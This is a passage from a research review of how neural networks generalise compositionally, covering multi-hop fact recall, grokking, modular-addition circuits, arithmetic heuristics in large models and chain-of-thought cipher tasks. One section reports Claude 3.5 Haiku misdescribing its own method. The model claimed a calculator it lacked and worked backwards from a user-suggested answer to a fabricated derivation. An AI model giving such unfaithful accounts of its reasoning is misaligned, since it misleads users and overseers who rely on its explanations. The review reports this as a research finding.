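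If this explanation is right, a network that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly should do better, because every fact would be available at every step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that a network that used four layers twice learned to combine unfamiliar facts, while an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, never did. With more repetitions, the looped networks could also answer questions with more steps than those in training, although too many repetitions made them worse.

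Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that ordinary networks could handle an unfamiliar first fact if the second was familiar, but not the reverse. A looped version got 97% of questions right when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 84% when both were.

An ordinary transformer can also succeed with modified training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) repeated every fact in the training data with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position of a second lookup step. Accuracy on combinations of unfamiliar facts rose from near zero to perfect, but it did not rise when they repeated only the unfamiliar facts this way.

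Chang and colleagues' definition suggests why the network succeeds, although it strictly applies only to inputs of one fixed length. The familiar facts show that questions have the same answers whether they use the placeholder with "Michelle" or "Barack's wife", which makes the two interchangeable. So the network's success may be partly pattern matching with better coverage.

### From random tables to language

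Language has many regularities that random tables lack. The same relations apply to millions of people, and a fact can serve as any step in a chain. Facts also differ greatly in how often they appear. Chang and colleagues point out that rare combinations may have too few supporting contexts, so in practice they would fall outside the coverage even though they are in distribution.

Training on ordinary sentences does not by itself remove the limit. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on English biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of direct questions but almost no two-step ones, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding two-step examples about some of the people raised accuracy on new two-step questions about that group to 76% with the best mix of examples. Two-step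 accuracy stayed at 1–2% with all nine mixes for people who appeared only in plain biographies.

Zhang and colleagues' looped networks did much better on sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The GPT-2-type version got 79% right when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 66% when both were. So networks can generalise in this way on ordinary sentences, though a standard transformer may need help.

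Large language models show a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' result would explain this if the real fact came second, since it probably appears in many combinations in ordinary text.

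Some newer models do fairly well at combining two real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

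A model that gets a two-step question wrong may not know one of the facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by using only questions whose individual facts the model could recall. They tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Working from memory, the three main models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of four-step ones. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, all three got every two-step question right. This helps to explain why chain of thought, which adds the intermediate facts to the input, helps so much on these questions.

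Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, followed by a question. Guessing would score 33.3%, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

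Scale therefore seems to help more with language than it did with random tables. Larger models may be learning to reuse operations and exploit regularities, as the other two mechanisms would require. But more training text also contains more supporting contexts, so better coverage might produce the same gains. Researchers can't separate these explanations using accuracy on real facts unless they also know how often each fact served as a second step in the training text.

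## Addition in small and large networks

Addition follows a simple, undisputed rule, so it is a good test of whether a network has learned a rule or only a collection of cases. Small networks that add are also simple enough for researchers to work out their method from the parameters instead of inferring it from accuracy alone.

### Sudden success on held-out sums

The best-studied form is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and 7 is subtracted from any total of 7 or more, so 3 + 6 gives 2.

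Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested them on the remaining entries. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. With half of the division table, a network fitted its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but barely improved on the remaining entries before step 100,000. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100% by about a million steps. This was the first report of grokking, the delayed generalisation that Wang and colleagues later saw with two-step questions.

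The networks took much longer to generalise when they trained on less of the table. For one operation, which combines rearrangements of five objects, they needed about 25–30% of the table. Around that point, removing another 1% added 40–50% to the median training time. The networks never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they only memorised their examples even with 95% of the table. That operation has a short formula, so a network may fail to find a rule even when the data follow one.

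### A circuit built from cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right. Each number appeared in nearly 70 training pairs on average, so the held-out pairs were new combinations of familiar numbers. The network had no tokens for numbers above 112, so the experiment tested compositional generalisation but not generalisation to larger numbers.

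The network places each number on a circle. At a given frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

These give the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

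score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer this happens at every frequency, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. Here are the scores for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
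| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5. The network never has to subtract 7, because the circle closes on itself.

A single frequency would also favour the right answer, but only slightly. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the neighbouring numbers 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and each neighbour about −2.

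To check that the network worked this way, Nanda and colleagues edited its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons, the small units that do much of a layer's computation, with simple trigonometric formulas without changing the accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network was not looking up stored answers. The network also found its circular description by itself, whereas the network in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* had to be given one.

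Nanda and colleagues then traced when the circuit had appeared during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. The circuit grew gradually between then and pass 9,400, but accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, presumably because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised part faded.

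They attribute the change to weight decay, a common training step that keeps shrinking all the parameters, because the circuit can work with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint. However, Power and colleagues produced their million-step example without it, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums. Multiplication looked even messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks convert it into addition, much as a slide rule does with logarithms. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that if p is prime and zero is left out, multiplication modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers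 renamed.

### Rules of thumb in large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and seem to do it less neatly than small networks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four large models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave the model a problem, replaced one part of its computation with the same part from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the upper 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

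Most of these neurons implement rough rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to features such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they give 158 more support than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their categories of heuristics covered 91% of the important neurons.

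They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. With no neurons switched off, more rules applied on average to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the rules gave the correct answer slightly weaker support on the problems it got wrong.

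This lies somewhere between memorising sums and following an algorithm. Each rule covers many sums, so the model can answer some it has never seen, but the rules are not guaranteed to produce the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read one digit at a time may work differently.

Two complementary rules can be enough to find a sum. In a 2025 study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Another finds the last digit, using a pattern of internal activity that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Since the answer must end in 5, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify 95. A blog review, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compares the last-digit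 step to the multiplication tables that children memorise. Finding the last digit is also addition modulo 10, so this path performs the same kind of calculation as the cosine circuit, though apparently by lookup.

Researchers have not agreed on how language models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for separate digit positions. It also describes a rival proposal, in which language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, as the small networks do. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic patterns are real but only part of the mechanism. The method may also depend on how good the model is at arithmetic. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), strong models had a clear division between the parts that move information between tokens and the parts that combine it, while weak models did not.

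### Explanations that do not match the method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The paths they traced inside the model did not follow that method. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but separately learned to produce the answers by whatever method predicted them best.

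The same study found mismatches between Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought and its internal computation. The model can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one test it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no trace of a real calculation. In another, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain of thought consistently ended at those. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal computation.

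Lindsey and colleagues had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these examples, and their method can miss parts of a computation, so we don't know how often a model's explanation differs from the method it used. But a model's description of a schoolbook method is clearly poor evidence that it used that method. The mismatch doesn't make the hidden method bad, since it gave the correct answer, 95.

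### Longer numbers

Adding numbers with dozens of digits requires a procedure that works for any number of columns, and small models usually fail to learn one. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy drops sharply when numbers are even one digit longer than those in training. It attributes this to the way transformers encode position, which works poorly for token distances absent from training. This fits Shintani's finding that extra zeros made a model fail at sums it could otherwise do.

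Carrying adds another difficulty when a model writes the leftmost digit first, because that digit can depend on carries from columns the model has not reached. Reversing the digits removes this problem, but the addition-only models in *Extrapolation by Association* already used reversed digits and still failed. Binary addition has only two digits to learn, yet *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers struggle to extend it to longer numbers without explicit hints about each digit's position. Its experiments train models on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and test them on numbers of up to 60 digits.

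Some networks can generalise to greater lengths. McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, describes a network that was first trained on many artificial languages with the same kind of syllable structure. It then learned a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, where standard networks needed 20,000, and handled words longer than any it had been trained on.

Large language models lose accuracy more gradually as sums get longer. Bie and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a hundred sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

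One type of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if the digits of one had shifted sideways. For example, it might add 1,234,560 to 555,555 instead of 123,456. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so most lengths leave one or two digits over at the end. It was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so reading digits one at a time is not an obvious fix.

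The other mistake is a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or add up to 10 and it doesn't. These errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that gets 2% of them wrong will get all 15 right in only 74% of these sums. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply on long sums even if the model nearly always carries correctly.

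Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, make a related case for reasoning models. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with chains of thought, on addition and other repetitive tasks. In their account, each step should draw on only a few tokens, but the model also picks up a little noise from irrelevant ones. The noise builds up with the length c, and the model makes a mistake once it passes a threshold. If there are two independent directions in which the model can go wrong, their formula reduces to

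accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A skill that seems to collapse at some length may thus have been slightly noisy all along.

The general formula fitted Flash and DeepSeek-R1 well on plain addition but failed completely for Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt spelled out a digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted all three models. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro had been using different methods at different lengths. If so, its problems included the lack of a consistent method as well as noise. The good fits do not prove the explanation, because a different assumption about how noise builds up worked comparably well.

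The decline in large models' accuracy is hard to interpret as a test of generalisation, because outsiders don't know how many 50-digit sums the training text contained. When it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short program and did much better. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

### Symbols inside vectors

Arithmetic also requires keeping track of which number goes where, since 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 have the same parts. If a network encoded each number as a vector and added the vectors, the two problems would have the same encoding. Traditional AI programs avoid this by working with symbols in labelled positions. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks learn to do something similar within their vectors.

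They draw on tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, developed in the late 1980s. Each element of a structure is a filler, and its position is a role. Suppose that the filler 4 has the vector (1, 2) and the filler 7 has (3, 1), while the roles "first" and "second" have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is a grid containing every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure:

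4 − 7: (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) + (3, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) = [1 3; 2 1]

7 − 4: (3, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 2) ⊗ (0, 1) = [3 1; 1 2]

The semicolons separate the rows. The two grids differ, and one can recover the filler in a given role by multiplying the grid by that role's vector. For example, [1 3; 2 1] times (1, 0) gives back (1, 2), the vector for 4. In a real network the role vectors need not be so tidy, so McCoy and colleagues allow for stretching, rotating and shifting:

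representation = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the fillers and roles, and W and b do the reshaping.

Their procedure, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form. The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles might be. They then fit the vectors in the formula, along with W and b, to match the network's internal representations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace those representations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

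The most detailed test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, with numbers from −9 to 9; logical syllogisms; predicting the output of short Python programs; and three ways of rewriting English sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's representations of each problem at all 25 layers. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. A version that recorded which tokens were present but not their positions did worse.

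Editing the representations gave more direct evidence that the model relies on this structure. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. When asked to put the sentence into the present tense, GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the representation of 3 to that of 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits also worked about 98% of the time. The average over 31 types of edit was 90%.

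McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly, and one of their results supports this. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the model's representation of the final full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly. When given the cleaner vectors from the formula, the same decoder reconstructed 96%, as if the formula had removed noise from a structure already there.

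McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula, when fitted without certain filler–role pairs, such as a particular word as the subject, could still predict the representations of those pairs. This should work only if the network combines fillers and roles systematically. On arithmetic, the formula did not clearly beat a baseline that guesses how to match the left-over fillers and roles, though it worked well on the other five tasks. The arithmetic result could be due to noise, or GPT-OSS may encode "7 in first place" as a single unit. That would be closer to the heuristics in Llama3-8B, many of which respond to particular values in particular positions.

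DISCOVER also can't show whether GPT-OSS multiplies by an algorithm or by rules of thumb, because it describes how a network represents a problem, not how it computes the answer. The researchers have to propose the roles themselves, and a successful fit doesn't show that the network uses those roles, because a richer set can imitate a simpler one. They ran the detailed tests on only one model, with short problems in fixed formats.

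Compositional representations don't guarantee compositional generalisation either. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations that occurred in training, where the examples shape the vectors.

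## Letter-cipher chains and the recombination of learned steps

Letter ciphers allow a stricter test of compositional generalisation, because researchers can control exactly which operations appear together in training. Zhao and colleagues built a set of these puzzles, called DataAlchemy, and concluded that chains of thought mostly reproduce patterns from the training data. Two papers from late 2026 used similar multi-step tasks and reached a more favourable conclusion.

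### A shift and a rotation

DataAlchemy has two main operations. The shift moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The rotation moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCYR into CCYRN. A query contains a string of letters and the labels of two operations. The model must write the result of the first operation, repeat the label of the second, and then give the answer.

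Zhao and colleagues trained models on these puzzles from scratch, so that no earlier training could help. The models got the whole chain right every time when the test used a pair of operations from training. They scored 0.01% on a new pair of familiar operations, and 0% when the pair included an operation missing from training. Scoring the written step and the answer separately shows where the chains went wrong:

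| Pairs in training | Test pair | Step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the first operation correctly and then gave the wrong answer. A similar failure, which Zhao and colleagues print in full, suggests why. A model trained only on shift–rotate had to shift HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift. Its only mistake was to write the label for rotation next, instead of the label for a second shift. It then rotated UHFC correctly and answered HFCU.

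In the last two rows, the models gave right answers after wrong steps. Shifting and rotating give the same result in either order, so a model that kept the order it was trained on still reached the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then paired the rotation with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order mattered. The models got nothing right when they had to swap the order, and completed fewer than 10% of chains correctly on new pairs such as two reversals.

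Even the 0.01% was luck, because the shift and the rotation have the same effect on a few strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means they continued its training on new data, and included previously untrained pairs in about 15 of every 100,000 examples. The model quickly learned to handle these pairs. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar inputs.

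Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none right with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one produced a four-letter answer. Another, which had always applied two operations in training, wrote an overlong chain when the query required only one operation.

To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more tokens, and insertions did the most harm. However, the right answer isn't obvious when a string has a meaningless token in the middle, so some of these errors may be weak evidence about reasoning.

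### What the failures can establish

The 0% scores on operations missing from the training data are the least informative, because a model trained without examples of the rotation has no way to link its label to the operation.

New pairs of familiar operations are a fairer test, but a model can learn very little about what an operation is from only two of them. In the first row of the table, every training example that began with a rotation ended with a shift. A model could fit this data perfectly by always shifting after a rotation, without learning to obey the second label. A person who saw only these examples, with unfamiliar labels, might also be unsure which rule to follow.

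The model failed to guess an untrained pair but learned one from a handful of new examples. This quick recovery is also hard to explain as memorisation, because so few examples can't contain the answers for hundreds of thousands of other strings. The model must have generalised from them.

Zhao and colleagues' theoretical bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it allows failure without predicting it. Their second theorem is that the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem contains more new elements. But this follows directly from a premise of the proof, that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, so the theorem does not explain the decline.

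### Errors that add up

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ask when a model that has learned single steps will also get whole chains right. They treat a chain of thought as one predictor applied repeatedly. It reads the current state, such as the string so far and the operations still to do, and writes the next result, which becomes part of the next state. The model may therefore solve a ten-step problem without having trained on one.

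If every step is right, the answer is right too. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore no greater than the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. With ten steps and a 1% chance of a mistake at each, it is at most 10%. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for the loss:

loss on the answer ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (sum of the losses on the T steps)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one token, and k is the number of tokens in a step. The factor k / ln 2 converts losses into mistakes. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least ln 2. The average loss over the step's k tokens is then at least (ln 2) / k.

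The factor does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum of the losses usually grows with it. Liang and colleagues built a task in which any mistake spoils everything after it, and the final error grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as the error is small. The part of the bound that comes from limited training data grows more slowly, as √(T/n) for T steps and n examples per step, because a single predictor learns from the examples for all the steps.

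This is also an upper bound, so it can guarantee success but not failure. It has the advantage of covering combinations that never appeared in training, provided the individual steps are familiar. For unfamiliar steps, Liang and colleagues add a penalty that depends on how much the training and test steps differ. The bound is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, since a rotation straight after another may have been an unfamiliar step for their models.

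### Longer chains in Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove repeats, and move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model that had already trained on ordinary text, on several sets of examples containing about 5,000 steps each:

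| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step chains | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The model trained on three-step chains could handle nine-step chains, while the one trained only on final answers could not. Only 125 sequences of three operations are possible, so the 1,666 training chains probably included nearly all of them. The longer chains were therefore new mainly in their length and in how they joined familiar sequences.

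The model also made more mistakes per step in longer chains. If each step had been as reliable as in the three-step tests, the model would have got about 98% of nine-step chains right instead of 79%. Repeatedly doubling the letters produces very long strings, and the list of remaining operations is longer than any in training, so the individual steps may have become less similar to those in training.

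In another experiment, closer to Zhao and colleagues' test, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the multi-step training chains and showed it only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step chains ranged from 67%, when the missing operation was doubling, to 87%, when it was reversal. If the test chains used the five operations equally often, about 87% of them contained the missing one, so the model must usually have fitted it into the chain correctly.

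The model depended on a written record of the state. In the full format, each step restates the current string and lists the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this information, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%, though it hardly changed on three-step chains. Without the list, the model has to infer its progress from earlier text.

The examples may have taught the model this format more than the operations. Liang and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the steps in the training chains by deleting or scrambling parts of them, and accuracy barely changed. A model that had to learn each operation from these examples would probably have lost more accuracy.

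### Learning edges instead of paths

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, suggest why a record of the state helps so much. They place language models on a spectrum from pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning. The less of the preceding text each new token depends on, the closer the model is to the reasoning end.

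If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, the possible sequences can be drawn as a de Bruijn graph, which has a node for every run of c tokens. An edge leads from each run to any run made by dropping its oldest token and adding a new one at the end. With c = 3, for example, adding B to AAB leads to ABB. A chain of thought is a path through this graph. Nadgir and colleagues keep only edges that lead forwards, so every path ends.

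A graph can have far fewer edges than paths. Take a simplified graph in which each node is one of five operations at one of ten steps. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences, but only 225 edges, because each of the nine moves between steps has 25 possibilities. Nadgir and colleagues call a path covered when every edge on it has appeared somewhere in training, which is a different notion from Chang and colleagues' coverage. They proved that the average number of random paths needed to cover all but a fraction ε of them is at most

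number of edges / ε

To cover 95% of the sequences in this example, a learner would need at most 4,500 of them (225 / 0.05), or about one in 2,000. On average, about 130 would be enough, because each random sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of including any given edge.

If we draw Zhao and colleagues' puzzles in the same way, they have as many edges as paths. Two operations over two steps make four of each, so every new pair is also a new edge. A model could still get a new pair right if it used only the current string and the label next to it, but nothing in its training forced it to ignore the earlier text.

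Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers on random paths through such graphs, and the number of examples needed did grow in proportion to the number of edges. In the most extreme case, a transformer learned more than 95% of the paths after seeing about one in 100 billion of them. A path counted as learned if the model gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely, which is a fairly lenient standard.

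The transformers relied on structure that was visible in the tokens. In one experiment, Nadgir and colleagues divided each path into blocks and renamed the tokens differently in each block. The underlying graph stayed the same, but the same edge could look different in different blocks. The models needed about as many examples as expected if they had to learn each version separately. Shintani's small network had a similar weakness and failed at familiar sums when extra zeros moved the digits.

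### Equations, detours and stories

Nadgir and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

Every chain listed the operations, such as subtracting 10 from both sides. Some chains also included the resulting equation after each operation, others included it less often, and some never did. The written equation is the state, because it contains everything needed to finish the solution.

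When its chain of thought included the equation after every operation, the model got 97.3% of answers right. When the chain listed only the operations, it got 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for a model that answered without any chain of thought. So on this task, a chain that did not record the state barely helped. Even with the equations, accuracy dropped markedly on problems that needed more than 12 operations, the maximum in training, so the model had not learned a method that worked at any length.

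Writing the state also made the model easier to mislead. At each step, with 20% probability, Nadgir and colleagues replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as dividing both sides by 5. This never changes the solution, but the model has to undo the operation or work around it. The model that wrote every equation gave 333 correct answers under these conditions, while the one that wrote none gave 473.

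The second model seems to have been robust because its answers depended little on its own steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed an incorrect derivation, and with interference up to 35% did. For the model that wrote every equation, the share never exceeded 3%. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from another problem into that model's chain, it tended to solve the new equation, which is good evidence that its answers depended on its written steps.

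Nadgir and colleagues recommend recording the state at moderate intervals, to balance accuracy against robustness. But this trade-off may be avoidable. The training solutions were mostly direct, so a model also trained on detours and corrections might recover better.

In a second task, the model read stories about people moving objects and answered questions about what each person knew or believed. It got 86.6% right when it wrote out the relevant locations and beliefs after every event. When it only restated each event and its immediate effects, it got 43.8% right, even though these chains were about three-quarters as long. It got 69.4% right with a much shorter chain that picked out the key sentences, so length alone can't explain the benefit of tracking locations and beliefs.

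### Reasoning models with a short memory

Real chains of thought rarely record the state so neatly. To find out how much earlier text they need, Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two reasoning models, to the question and a sliding window of their most recent tokens. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its normal accuracy with these window sizes:

| Test | Window | Typical length of a correct chain |
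|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 70 tokens | over 990 tokens |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 400 tokens | over 4,000 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 tokens | over 6,000 tokens |

The larger model needed windows of the same size or smaller. When Qwen3-14B instead received the question and an equal number of randomly chosen earlier tokens, it kept only 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy on the three tests. This control is rather weak, because scattered tokens don't form readable text. An unbroken passage from earlier in the chain would have been a better comparison.

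The models could therefore do much of their work from the question and a short stretch of recent text, as Nadgir and colleagues' account predicts. But they lost a quarter of their accuracy, so some steps probably depended on earlier results. Depending on recent text is also not enough for reasoning. A program that predicted each word only from the previous one would be at the far reasoning end of the spectrum but would write nonsense. The recent text has to contain what the next step needs, and the model has to use it correctly.

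### Why similar puzzles gave opposite results

Pretraining alone does not explain the conflicting results. Qwen3-4B had been pretrained on a great deal of text before Atom-Task, but Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, and LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of new pairs right while Qwen3-14B got only 0.01%.

It isn't always necessary either. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on operations very similar to those Zhao and colleagues used. Each operation replaced the symbols in a string according to a fixed code. Each chain had five positions, and each position had four operations of its own plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, giving 5⁵, or 3,125, possible chains. After training on 30 to 100 of them, with every intermediate result written out, the models handled nearly all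 the rest.

| Study | Starting model | Operations | Chains in training | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Untrained | 2 | 3 pairs | 0.01% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Untrained | 21 | 30–100 five-step chains | Nearly 100% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 5 | 1,666 three-step chains | 79% at nine steps |

The most important difference is probably the variety of the training chains. When an operation appears with many different neighbours, a model can't predict it from the previous one and has to read the label. Theory also suggests that training on a few varied chains can be enough to learn many more. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* that for chains of T steps with D choices at each, a learner can in principle master all D^T tasks after training on a number roughly proportional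 to D. With two operations and two steps there are only four tasks, so there is hardly anything to gain.

Ramesh and colleagues also reproduced the kind of failure Zhao and colleagues saw. Their models did badly when an operation appeared in a position it had never occupied in training, unless the training data included some chains that broke the usual order. Models that had practised only one operation at a time could not combine operations at all. Qwen3-4B solved 92% of three-step chains after the same kind of practice, so pretraining probably helps a model combine steps, though it doesn't guarantee success.

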